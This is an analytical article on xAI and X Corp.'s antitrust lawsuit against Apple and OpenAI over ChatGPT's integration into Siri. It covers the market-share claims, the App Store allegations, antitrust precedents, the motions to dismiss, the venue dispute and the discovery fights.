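X Corp. and xAI allege that Apple has a monopoly in the US smartphone market and that OpenAI has one in the US market for generative AI chatbots. They put Apple's share at 65 percent and OpenAI's at 80 percent or more. They say Grok's share of the chatbot market has never exceeded a few percent.

When the US Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, it gave a similar figure for Apple's share of the smartphone market, just over 65 percent by revenue. iPhones cost more than most phones, so Apple's share of revenue is larger than its share of phones sold. Even 65 percent is near the lower end of what US courts have accepted as a monopoly. In a much-quoted 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and 33 percent was certainly too little.

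OpenAI's alleged market share is high enough to satisfy almost any court that accepts the proposed market definition. Most people use chatbots for free, so a share of revenue could differ widely from a share of users, visits or prompts. Which products are included in the market matters even more than how share is measured. Ordinary web search answers many of the same questions as chatbots, and if a court counted search as a competing product, OpenAI's share would fall.

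### The claim that 55 percent of prompts are closed to rivals

In 2024 Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day worldwide. X Corp. and xAI say that this was more than all the prompts people sent to generative AI chatbots, and that the integration gives OpenAI exclusive access to "up to 55 percent" of potential prompts. Working backwards from 55 percent gives the total they must have used for chatbots, about 1.23 billion prompts a day:

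1.5 billion ÷ (1.5 billion + 1.23 billion) = 55 percent

That total probably comes from OpenAI. In December 2024, Sam Altman said ChatGPT's users were sending about a billion messages a day. If ChatGPT had 80 percent of the market, all chatbots received about 1.25 billion messages a day, and the same calculation gives 54.5 percent.

The result depends on counting every request to Siri as a possible chatbot prompt. Many people ask Siri to set a timer or call someone, which it does without ChatGPT. The 1.5 billion also includes requests from older iPhones that can't run the integration and from people who never turned it on. The figure is also global, although the alleged market covers only the US. Musk's companies say "on information and belief" that the US percentage is similar, a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove.

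The table repeats the calculation with smaller shares of Siri's requests passed to ChatGPT, keeping other chatbot use at 1.23 billion prompts a day. The shares are hypothetical because Apple has not published how many requests Siri passes on.

| Siri requests that ChatGPT would answer | Share of prompts closed to rivals |
|---|---|
| All | 55 percent |
| Half | 38 percent |
| One in ten | 11 percent |
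| One in a hundred | 1 percent |

ChatGPT would have to answer more than half of all Siri requests to reach the 40 percent that courts have often looked for. Chatbot use has also grown, and in July 2025, a month before the suit, OpenAI reported 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, and still assuming that ChatGPT has 80 percent of the market, the share falls to about 32 percent even if every Siri request counts.

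Musk's companies could reply that they wrote "up to" 55 percent and "potential" prompts, and that people might ask Siri harder questions once it can answer them. The figure leaves out Writing Tools and the camera, and the percentage would be higher if a court counted only smartphone prompts. In *Microsoft*, the court said that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act even if they close off less than the usual 40 or 50 percent of the market. But if the real share is 1 percent, an antitrust case would be very hard to make under any approach.

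The 55 percent also conflicts with the claim that OpenAI has 80 percent of the market. If requests to Siri count as chatbot prompts, the market in 2024 was about 2.73 billion prompts a day, and ChatGPT's roughly one billion were only about 36 percent of it. OpenAI's share stays at 80 percent only if the market excludes Siri's requests, but then they can't be the part of the market that Apple closed. Musk's companies could try treating the 80 percent as measuring today's use and the 55 percent as measuring future growth, but they would then need evidence of how many Siri requests would become chatbot prompts.

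### The App Store allegations

Musk's companies accuse Apple of lowering rival apps in the App Store's rankings, keeping them out of its editorial features and delaying Grok's updates. They give detailed evidence only for the claim about editorial features.

That evidence comes from 24 August 2025, the day before they sued. X Corp. and xAI compared the places of several apps in the charts for free apps in their categories with Apple's choices for "Must-Have Apps", the first list people see when they open the store's Apps page:

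| App | Place in its category's chart | In "Must-Have Apps"? |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1st in News | No |
| Grok | 2nd in Productivity | No |
| Tinder | 9th in Lifestyle | Yes, in second place |
| Dropbox | 24th in Productivity | Yes |

ChatGPT was the only chatbot on the list. Comparing the list with the charts shows that Apple's editors did not simply follow the rankings, but an editorial list that did so would have little purpose. The comparison does not show why they chose ChatGPT. They may have wanted to help Apple's partner, or to include one chatbot on a short list and picked the best known.

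The complaint has no similar evidence that Apple altered the charts. It often accuses Apple of "deprioritizing" rivals in its "rankings", but it also uses "rankings" to refer to "Must-Have Apps". It cites the charts to show that X and Grok are popular enough to belong on that editorial list. This makes it hard for Musk's companies to argue that the same charts were rigged against them, unless they mean that both apps should have ranked even higher.

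A ranking also means little unless the reader knows which chart it comes from. AppleInsider found that when Musk posted in August, X was first in News but only 38th among all free apps, while Grok was sixth overall. News is a smaller category, so an app needs fewer downloads to lead it. According to data from the research firm Appfigures, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Musk accuses Apple of giving OpenAI preferential treatment in App Store rankings* (2025), Grok climbed that summer from about 60th to 29th after xAI launched its Grok 4 model, then to fifth once xAI made the model free worldwide. Apple was therefore not keeping Grok out of the upper part of the chart, though these rankings don't rule out some interference near the top.

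Journalists also mixed up the lists. An Associated Press report published by Fortune listed the App Store's top apps on 12 August as TikTok, Tinder, Duolingo, YouTube and Bumble, with ChatGPT seventh. That list was probably "Must-Have Apps", where Tinder was also second on 24 August, rather than a chart of the most popular apps. On the day of the suit, *Musk's X and xAI Sue Apple and OpenAI* (Crouse, 2025) reported that ChatGPT was first among the top free apps. Neither X nor Grok appeared in that section or in another called "Popular Apps".

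The accusation about App Review has the least support. Musk's companies say that Apple delayed approval of updates to the Grok app, but the passage doesn't identify any update or give dates or lengths for the delays. A complaint need not contain all the evidence, but xAI could have included these details without seeing Apple's records, because it knows when it submitted each version and when Apple approved it. The passage is a little more specific about requests to be featured, which Apple allegedly rejected when the Grok app launched and when xAI added Imagine, its image and video generator.

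The complaint quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, to suggest a motive. He called the store's rules "arbitrary" and said Apple had "struggled with using the App Store as a weapon against competitors". He also said Apple had favoured its own apps and removed competitors' apps for invented reasons. Shoemaker left Apple in 2016, years before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT is not Apple's own app. His remarks make such conduct easier to believe, but they are not evidence about Grok.

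Musk's companies also argue that Apple's standards don't explain Grok's absence from "Must-Have Apps". Apple says that it holds apps to high standards of privacy, security and content, but the complaint says that "Must-Have Apps" has included Crunchyroll, a streaming service accused in court of disclosing users' personal information, and Twitch, another streaming service, sued for allegedly forbidding users to criticize it. These examples undercut any claim that Apple's editors choose only apps with spotless records, but the editors could still prefer Tinder to Grok because more people want it.

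### The legal claims

The federal claims rest on the two main sections of the Sherman Act. Section 1 covers agreements between companies, while Section 2 also covers what a monopolist does alone.

| Claim | Aimed at | What Musk's companies must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: agreement that restrains trade | Apple and OpenAI | The deal harmed competition in a relevant market, and its benefits do not justify the harm |
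| Section 2: monopolization of smartphones | Apple | Apple has monopoly power and kept it by shutting out rivals, rather than by making a better phone |
| Section 2: monopolization of chatbots | OpenAI | OpenAI has monopoly power and kept it by shutting out rivals, rather than by making a better chatbot |
| Texas law | Apple and OpenAI | Much the same under the Texas antitrust statute, which courts read in line with federal law |

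Under Section 1, a court usually weighs an exclusive deal's harm against its benefits and asks whether the companies could have gained the same benefits in a less restrictive way. X Corp. and xAI argue that Apple could have let users choose a chatbot. They say Grok already has an interface that lets other companies' software use it, and that Motorola has made deals with several chatbot companies for its phones.

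Musk's companies also reject security as a reason for choosing OpenAI alone. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, had lobbied against the deal because he thought OpenAI untrustworthy, but the corporate development team overruled him. Musk expressed similar distrust in posts in June 2024. Giannandrea's objection would help the companies counter a defence that OpenAI was especially trustworthy, but doubts about one outside chatbot give Apple little reason to add several more.

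Private companies must also show that the conduct injured them in a way that antitrust law is meant to prevent. xAI can show this fairly directly for chatbots because it sells one. This is harder for smartphones because neither xAI nor X Corp. makes phones, so their injury in that market depends on super apps they were still developing.

Musk's companies justified suing in Fort Worth partly by pointing to Apple's nearly 20 Texas stores and the data center OpenAI was building in Abilene. On 13 November 2025, Judge Pittman refused to dismiss the suit without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

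### What Musk's companies want

X Corp. and xAI want a jury trial, "billions in damages" and a court order to stop the conduct. They are suing under two sections of the Clayton Act, another federal antitrust law. Section 4 lets an injured business recover three times its losses, plus its legal costs. Section 16 lets a court prohibit conduct that threatens further harm.

A court could end any exclusivity in the deal without giving Grok a place in Siri. Apple could then add Gemini or Claude and still leave Grok out, unless the court also ordered it to offer users a choice that included Grok.

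To set damages, a jury would have to estimate how many people would have picked Grok over ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude if they could have chosen their iPhone's chatbot. It could count only the profit xAI lost because of unlawful conduct, so it would have to leave out people who preferred another chatbot anyway. Grok's share of a few percent makes a claim of billions harder to support, because Musk's companies would have to show that the share was so small largely because of Apple and OpenAI, even though ChatGPT was far ahead before the integration began.

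## How did Apple and OpenAI answer, and how strong is the case?

On 30 September 2025, Apple and OpenAI each asked Judge Pittman to dismiss the suit. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The companies therefore could not win by disputing those facts. They argued that the complaint failed to allege essential parts of a claim, above all an agreement to keep other chatbots out of the iPhone's operating system.

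### The motions and the replies

Apple's lawyers wrote that the deal with OpenAI is "expressly not exclusive" and that Apple's intention to add other chatbots was "public and widely known", according to Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over AI competition* (2025). They argued that most of the suit fails without an exclusive agreement. BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* quotes them as saying, "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful." They added that iPhone owners could get other chatbots as apps or through a browser, and that X and Grok ranked high in the App Store charts.

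Apple also called the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*. That description is fair for the smartphone half of the suit, where the injury depends on super apps that Musk's companies haven't finished, built on a chatbot that still trails its rivals. It is less fair for the chatbot half, because Grok and ChatGPT already compete for the same users.

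Apple's lawyers said the suit would in effect force Apple to partner with every chatbot maker, whatever the technical feasibility or commercial terms, and "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". That argument overstates what Musk's companies had to prove. They could win by showing that Apple had promised OpenAI to keep rivals out and that the promise harmed competition, and a court could then just cancel the promise. Apple's objection is stronger against an order to open Siri to other chatbots, because a judge would have to decide which ones were good enough and on what terms.

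The feasibility point soon became less important. Musk's companies demanded OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have built in Grok. OpenAI offered to give up any argument that its code made this infeasible, according to the January 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Musk's companies rejected the offer, and the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI hand over the code.

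In its own motion, OpenAI focused on injury. It described the integration as "an option for certain features on certain iPhones" and said that Musk's companies had alleged no more than speculative harm from it, according to The Star's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (2025) and MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). OpenAI concluded that the companies had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claims. In *Associated General Contractors* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how direct an antitrust injury is and how speculative the damages are. Because xAI sells a competing chatbot, its case is stronger on the directness of the injury than on the damages.

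OpenAI also accused Musk of "a campaign of lawfare", meaning the use of lawsuits as a weapon against a competitor. It repeated the charge in December 2025, telling the court that the suit was "just one in a series" meant to give xAI an edge, according to MLex's *OpenAI opposes X Corp.'s motion to compel in US antitrust litigation* (2025). On a web page about its disputes with Musk, OpenAI lists his defeats, including the Oakland verdict, a case that a federal court in California dismissed and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator rejected.

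These defeats have little bearing on whether this suit is valid, though they may affect how people see Musk. Companies that sue competitors under antitrust law usually hope to gain from it. The Supreme Court said in *Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993) that a lawsuit, whatever its motive, is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. OpenAI would struggle to meet that test because the questions about Apple's contract are serious.

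In October, Musk's companies answered that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve their monopolies (Perlman, 2025, *X Defends Antitrust Case Over Apple's Deal With OpenAI*). When OpenAI replied on 4 November, it quoted Musk's companies as saying that what the agreement "actually says" was "legally irrelevant" (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims*). They thought it enough to allege that iOS had no other built-in chatbot and that Apple had so far turned some others down. Apple replied that no court had accepted this theory, and that every case Musk's companies cited involved terms that demanded exclusivity "expressly or in practice" (MLex, 2025, *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims*).

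### Is a deal exclusive if Apple builds in only one chatbot?

Courts do look past a contract's wording. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court said that a contract without an express ban can still count as exclusive if its practical effect is to stop the buyer from using a competitor's goods. Two appeals court rulings show how this can happen:

- In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), Eaton gave truck makers rebates for buying most of their transmissions from it. They could buy elsewhere, but they risked losing the rebates and perhaps their supply.
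- In *United States v. Dentsply* (2005), dealers in artificial teeth could stop buying from Dentsply at any time, but Dentsply did not let them add a competitor's teeth to their range.

Eaton and Dentsply both lost, so the words "expressly not exclusive" don't settle the question. But both rulings support Apple's reply, because each seller used its terms or its power over supply to keep buyers away from competitors. Musk's companies needed to allege similar pressure from OpenAI, such as better terms for Apple if it left Gemini out. They mainly pointed to the result, a single chatbot in iOS, which Apple could have produced without making any promise.

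*Roland Machinery v. Dresser* (1984) shows how demanding a court can be on this point. Dresser, which made construction equipment, dropped a dealer soon after the dealer signed up with a competitor. The appeals court still found no exclusive agreement, because Dresser's dislike of disloyal dealers did not prove that the dealer had promised to be loyal.

The most helpful precedent for Musk's companies is *United States v. Google* (2024). Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly with contracts that made it the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser and many other products. Users could switch search engines, but few did, and he treated the contracts as exclusive in practice. Musk's companies make much the same argument about people who ask Siri out of habit.

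The similarity is limited. Apple had agreed to make Google the default, and Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 under their deal. Safari uses Google from the start, whereas ChatGPT stays off until the phone's owner turns it on. People are much less likely to stick with a service out of habit if they have to turn it on first.

### When may a company refuse a rival?

If OpenAI did not require exclusivity, the suit becomes a complaint that Apple chose not to build in Grok. US law usually protects such choices. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may generally choose whom it deals with. It repeated this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), where a customer of a competing phone company complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its network. The Court feared that forced sharing would discourage companies from building such infrastructure, and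 it thought judges were badly suited to setting prices and terms. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), it refused to let competitors avoid this rule by complaining about the prices a phone company charged.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the leading exception. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains withdrew from a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company because that company had given up immediate profit to hurt a smaller competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court later placed this ruling "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability.

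Musk's companies have a weak claim to the *Aspen* exception. They allege that Apple gave up possible revenue from other chatbots, which resembles the sacrifice in *Aspen*. But Grok was never integrated into Siri, so Apple did not end a profitable arrangement. Apple and xAI also do not compete directly the way the two ski companies did.

An agreement between Apple and OpenAI to exclude others would be different, because a company's freedom to choose its own partners does not extend to restricting another company's choice. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper acted unlawfully by refusing advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. If OpenAI supplied ChatGPT on condition that Apple keep Grok, Claude and Gemini out, Musk's companies could make a similar argument. The contract may decide which set of precedents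 applies, so it is not "legally irrelevant".

### How much foreclosure do courts require?

In *Tampa Electric* the Supreme Court set no minimum and asked whether a contract closes off competition in "a substantial share" of the market. The results have varied with the circumstances:

| Case | Share of the market affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Standard Oil of California v. United States* (1949) | 6.7 percent | Unlawful; the other large oil companies used similar contracts |
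| *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961) | Less than 1 percent | Lawful, although the contract ran for 20 years |
| *Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco* (1997) | 38 percent | Lawful; competitors had other ways to sell, and dealers could leave on 60 days' notice |
| *United States v. Google* (2024) | About 50 percent | Unlawful |

Since *Tampa Electric*, courts have rarely condemned an exclusive contract over a market share as small as the one in the 1949 ruling, which limits how much that ruling can help Musk's companies. *Omega* is probably the worst precedent for them. Gilbarco's petrol-pump dealers agreed to sell no other brand, but the appeals court found that competitors could sell directly to petrol stations or recruit other dealers. Grok can likewise reach users through its app and website, and ChatGPT became the largest chatbot that way before Apple built it in.

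*Dentsply* offers a partial answer. Competing makers of artificial teeth could sell directly to dental laboratories, but the court found that this was no practical substitute for selling through dealers. Musk's companies would need to show that offering an app is no practical substitute for being available through Siri. That might be true for a driver who can't touch the phone, but it is hard to believe for someone who wants to write a long document or edit a picture.

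Judge Mehta's method of measuring foreclosure would help them in one respect. He counted all searches made through the defaults covered by Google's contracts, without working out which ones a competitor would have won. A court that took the same approach to iPhones could count every prompt that ChatGPT receives through the integration. But that would not justify the alleged 55 percent, which also counts requests that Siri handles alone.

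### Is there a separate market for chatbots?

Courts define a market by asking which products buyers regard as reasonable substitutes. In the *Cellophane* case (1956), du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States. It won because the Supreme Court put cellophane in a wider market with waxed paper, foil and other wrapping materials, where cellophane's share was below 20 percent. OpenAI wants a court to treat chatbots the same way, as one of several tools for finding information and writing.

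In *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court recognized that a smaller market can exist inside a larger one. It listed practical signs of such a market, including industry recognition of the product as separate, special characteristics and uses, and distinct customers and prices. Chatbots show several of these signs. Companies sell them under separate subscriptions, analysts track their use separately, and people use them to draft letters, explain contracts or correct computer code, tasks that a list of web links can't do.

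Evidence from the Google case is mixed on whether chatbots are replacing search engines. Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen in April for the first time, and he attributed this to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. In September 2025 Judge Mehta wrote that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, but that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines.

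A court in Fort Worth would ask whether search engines can replace chatbots, not whether chatbots can replace search engines. Suppose one company owned every chatbot and made them all slightly worse or more expensive. If enough people went back to ordinary search that the company lost money, search would belong in the same market. Otherwise, chatbots would form a market of their own. People who ask for facts might leave, while people who ask for help with writing or programming probably would not. Musk's companies therefore have a reasonable argument for a separate market, though its boundaries are getting harder to draw as Google puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

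OpenAI's share of even that narrower market seems to have fallen. Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimated that ChatGPT received about 87 percent of worldwide visits to the main chatbot sites in early 2025 and about 65 percent in January 2026. Gemini rose from about 6 percent to more than 20 percent over the same period, while Grok stayed in the low single digits. These figures exclude mobile apps and Siri requests and include visits from outside the United States, so they can't directly test the 80 percent in the complaint. Still, the decline is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI had locked up the market.

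The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Pittman, said in *Domed Stadium Hotel v. Holiday Inns* (1984) that a company normally needs at least 50 percent of a market to be guilty of monopolization. In *Exxon v. Berwick Bay*, the same year, it observed that courts rarely find monopolization below 70 percent. OpenAI's alleged 80 percent share is above both thresholds.

Gemini's growth also suggests that a chatbot can gain many users without a place in Siri. Musk's companies could fairly object that Google can promote Gemini through its own search engine, browser and phone software, and that xAI has nothing on that scale. But they would still have to explain why Gemini grew so much and Grok so little while Apple had integrated neither chatbot.

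The date at which a court measures monopoly power may also matter. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because the agency had to show that Meta currently had monopoly power, and TikTok and YouTube had become serious competitors. The same reasoning could hurt Musk's companies if they ask for an order about OpenAI's future conduct. It would weaken a damages claim less, because damages concern the period when the companies say they lost business.

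### Could no rival reach first place in the charts?

In an August 2025 post quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk*, Musk called it "impossible" for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place.

DeepSeek had already reached first place in January 2025, weeks after Apple released the ChatGPT integration. Fortune (2025) noted that X users, and Grok itself, also named Perplexity, an AI search app, as an example. Perplexity's best-known time in first place was in India, after a phone company there offered its customers free subscriptions, so it is poor evidence about the US chart. In September 2025, a few weeks after Musk's post, Google's Gemini replaced ChatGPT at the top. heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts* attributed this to the popularity of Nano Banana, Google's new image model.

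Musk's claim was therefore false when he made it. DeepSeek is a better counterexample than Gemini because it was a little-known Chinese company with no Apple partnership. Gemini rose after Musk had threatened and sued Apple, when any interference would have been riskier, and Google was already one of Apple's most important business partners.

Neither example rules out a smaller or more selective bias. Apple could have held Grok back by a few places while letting DeepSeek and Gemini rise, or made first place harder but not impossible to reach. A very large burst of downloads might overcome a handicap that would keep a moderately popular app in fifth place.

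The counterexamples also can't refute the main claim, about the integration, because a chatbot can top the App Store and still have no place in Siri. But they do weaken it, because the chart mostly reflects recent downloads, so each time a competitor reached first place, many iPhone owners were choosing to install it. That makes the App Store look like the kind of alternative route to customers that saved Gilbarco in *Omega*. However, a week at the top doesn't show lasting use, and DeepSeek soon fell back.

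### Apple's dealings with Google and other chatbot makers

Apple told the court that it intended to add other chatbots, and some public evidence supported this. Google's Sundar Pichai had confirmed talks about bringing Gemini to the iPhone, according to heise online. But in September 2025, 15 months after Apple and OpenAI had announced their deal, ChatGPT was still the only chatbot in Siri.

Apple's later conduct better supports its account. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's AI models on Gemini. Apple's reported plan to open Siri to other chatbots in iOS 27 also fits what it had told the court.

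The agreement with Google is only indirect evidence about the OpenAI contract. It put Google's technology underneath Siri, and a contract could allow that while forbidding Apple to offer users a second chatbot alongside ChatGPT. Opening Siri to other chatbots would be more direct evidence, but it could have several explanations. Apple may always have been free to do it, an exclusive period may have ended, or the lawsuit may have made the old arrangement too risky.

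Apple's choice of Gemini is hard to reconcile with the claim that Apple was protecting OpenAI's monopoly, because it gave OpenAI's largest competitor a central role in Apple's software. Musk's companies could argue that Apple has merely replaced one favoured large company with another and that Grok is no better off. That may be true, but antitrust law protects competition among chatbots and does not guarantee a place for any one of them.

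The changes also affect which remedies would be useful. If users can pick another chatbot, a court order ending OpenAI's exclusivity would achieve little, but Musk's companies could still seek damages for the period when ChatGPT was the only choice. That period began in December 2024 and lasted well over a year. This is a long time for a product that changes every few months, but much shorter than the 20-year contract that the Supreme Court allowed in *Tampa Electric*.

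### What the Justice Department's case says about smartphones

The Justice Department's 2024 case against Apple in New Jersey, which 19 states and the District of Columbia eventually joined, supports the half of xAI's suit that concerns smartphones. On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals refused to dismiss any part of that case (Neals, 2025, *Opinion*).

For that stage of the case, Judge Neals accepted both a US smartphone market and a narrower one for "performance" smartphones, which excludes the cheapest models. The government put Apple's share at 65 percent of the broader market and 70 percent of the narrower one. Apple objected that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power below 75 percent, and that the government should have measured share by phones sold instead of revenue. Neals followed courts in his own region that had accepted shares of 60 percent or more, and left the choice between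 phones and revenue for later.

He also found plausible reasons why competitors could not easily take Apple's customers. According to the government, fewer than 10 percent of US smartphone buyers are first-time buyers, and nearly 90 percent of iPhone owners replace their phone with another iPhone. Amazon, Microsoft, HTC and LG had all failed to establish themselves in the market.

The government's theory about super apps is similar to that of Musk's companies but more detailed about what Apple did. An Apple manager warned that letting super apps become the main way to play games, book cars and pay for things would "let the barbarians in at the gate". Apple allegedly made super apps show the small programs inside them in a plain text list, barred them from sorting the programs into categories and kept the programs from using Apple's payment system.

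Musk's companies can cite the ruling to show that a judge has taken the smartphone market they allege and the threat from super apps seriously, but it doesn't help them much beyond that. A New Jersey ruling does not bind a Texas judge, and Apple's 65 percent share falls between the Fifth Circuit's benchmarks of 50 and 70 percent.

The bigger difference is in what Apple allegedly did. The government alleges that Apple wrote rules that made super apps worse. Musk's companies mainly allege that Apple slowed Grok by choosing ChatGPT for Siri, which might in turn slow a future super app. Neals held that the usual freedom to refuse to deal with rivals did not protect Apple because the government was challenging restrictions on developers and users. Apple has a better claim to that freedom when it chooses a chatbot for its own assistant.

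Neals did say that courts should judge a monopolist's conduct as a whole. Musk's companies could use this to present the ChatGPT deal as part of a long campaign against super apps, but they would still have to show that the deal caused some of the harm.

### The order of 13 November 2025

Judge Pittman denied both motions in a brief order. According to iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025), he wrote that the issues were "more well-suited for adjudication" by summary judgment, a ruling without trial after the parties have gathered evidence, and that nobody should read his order as a judgment on the merits. He also told the parties to file further arguments, according to Bloomberg Law. *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says* (Varona, 2025) reported that he suggested it might be best to resolve the suit without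 a jury trial.

Musk's companies could continue their suit, but even a fully reasoned refusal to dismiss would have meant only that their allegations, if true, made a plausible claim. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), also an antitrust case, the Supreme Court told judges to dismiss implausible claims early, partly because gathering evidence is expensive. In the government's case against Apple, Judge Neals spent 33 pages on that question and explained which allegations were enough and why. Pittman put the question off in Musk's case, and his order does not show whether he thought a deal could be exclusive without an exclusive contract, whether chatbots form a market or whether Grok had suffered any injury. Apple and OpenAI could make all their arguments again at summary judgment, this time with the contract in evidence.

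## What came out while the two sides gathered evidence?

The public learned little about the deal between Apple and OpenAI during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. Companies exchange this material in private, and outsiders usually see it only if someone files it in court unsealed. From November 2025 to the summer of 2026, most of the news was about who had to hand over what and OpenAI's accusation that xAI had destroyed evidence.

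### Why the case is in Fort Worth

Musk's companies filed the suit in Fort Worth, and neither Apple nor OpenAI formally asked to move it. X Corp. is based in Bastrop, about 200 miles to the south, and Apple and OpenAI are based in California (Newsio, 2025). In 2024, X Corp. had used another courthouse in the same federal district to sue advertisers over an alleged boycott, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

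On 1 October 2025 Judge Pittman told the parties to explain what the case had to do with Fort Worth, and gave Apple and OpenAI until 9 October to request a transfer. Musk's companies stressed the court's speed, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Apple said the case had no factual connection to the area but that a transfer would be inappropriate at that stage. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in Northern California, but neither company asked for a transfer.

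Pittman was openly reluctant to keep the case. His 16 October order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *X Corp., et al. v. Apple, Inc., et al*, describes the case's links to Fort Worth as minimal "at best". He noted that Apple sells iPhones and OpenAI offers ChatGPT there, as they do everywhere else in the country. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, which Musk's companies had mentioned, is in the same district but a different division. "Venue is not a continental breakfast," he wrote, quoting one of his earlier rulings. He then encouraged the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth and gave them a link to the city's business services.

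Pittman said he had no other option because the Fifth Circuit had raised the standard for transfers "to new heights". In 2024 that court stopped him from sending a dispute over credit card late fees to Washington. He has still transferred cases since then, including a nicotine pouch maker's suit against the Food and Drug Administration. In March 2026, at the request of government lawyers, he sent that suit to North Carolina, where the company has its headquarters (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Moves FDA Case From Texas Court, Deepening Venue Showdown*, 2026). Pittman counted the lack of a motion from Apple or OpenAI as one reason to keep Musk's case, so OpenAI may have lost a real chance of a transfer by not filing one.

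Musk's companies did get a fast court. Pittman ruled on the motions to dismiss less than 12 weeks after they sued, while the Justice Department's New Jersey case against Apple took about 15 months to reach the same step. The fast pace also meant that the two sides fought over evidence within a few months. By 22 January 2026 the docket had more than 135 entries, and the magistrate judge, Hal Ray, described it as full of "countless discovery disputes".

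### OpenAI's source code

Ray made that remark in an order refusing Musk's companies access to OpenAI's source code. The companies wanted the code to answer a possible defence that Apple could not feasibly have built Grok, or several chatbots at once, into iOS.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had already produced technical descriptions of the relevant APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another's. It also offered two compromises. Both sides could agree not to use proprietary source code as evidence, or OpenAI could give up arguments about technical infeasibility that depended on source code. Musk's companies accepted neither. In Ray's view, they were telling a competitor to hand over its most sensitive information or admit that Grok could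 have gone into the iPhone.

Ray found the code irrelevant because he could not see how it would help show whether Apple unlawfully excluded Grok and conspired with OpenAI, which is what the case is about. He also found the request disproportionate. He wrote that the other side must show it tried to get the information elsewhere before a court orders a company to reveal something so sensitive, and Musk's companies had not shown this.

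The ruling leaves open whether Apple could have built in Grok. Ray wrote that Musk's companies still had "ample opportunities" to gather evidence about it. He was probably right that OpenAI's code would add little, because the answer depends on Apple's software and on Grok, and xAI already knows how Grok connects to other companies' products.

Musk's companies still had a sensible reason to reject the second compromise, which covered only infeasibility related to source code. Apple or OpenAI could have accepted it and still argued that Grok was too slow, too insecure or too expensive to run inside Siri.

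It is also unclear how firmly OpenAI argued that integrating Grok was impossible. 9to5Mac, citing the public filings, reported that OpenAI had argued this, but Ray's order mentions only a defence that Musk's companies wanted to be able to rebut. Such a claim would be hard to reconcile with Apple's statement that it intended to add other chatbots. If Apple could add Gemini or Claude, it would need to identify an obstacle specific to Grok. Musk's companies would therefore probably find it easier to show that Grok could be integrated than to show that Apple promised OpenAI it would keep other chatbots out.

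### The disappearing messages

On 2 February 2026 OpenAI accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents. It told the court that xAI's staff did business over Signal and X's messaging service, XChat, both of which can delete messages automatically. According to OpenAI, the only nonpublic documents Musk's companies had produced by then were a handful of corporate policies.

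OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to 25 July 2025 and left a month before Musk's companies sued. He made several claims:

- Disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company". John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, told him to use them as soon as he joined.
- He discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, and Musk set the messages to disappear within a week.
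- His messages covered xAI's strategy and finances, and how Grok performed against ChatGPT and other rivals.
- The more sensitive the information, the sooner executives had the message disappear.
- He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

The messages about Grok's performance could matter most. If xAI's executives privately blamed Grok's small market share on its quality or price, OpenAI would want a jury to read that before setting any damages.

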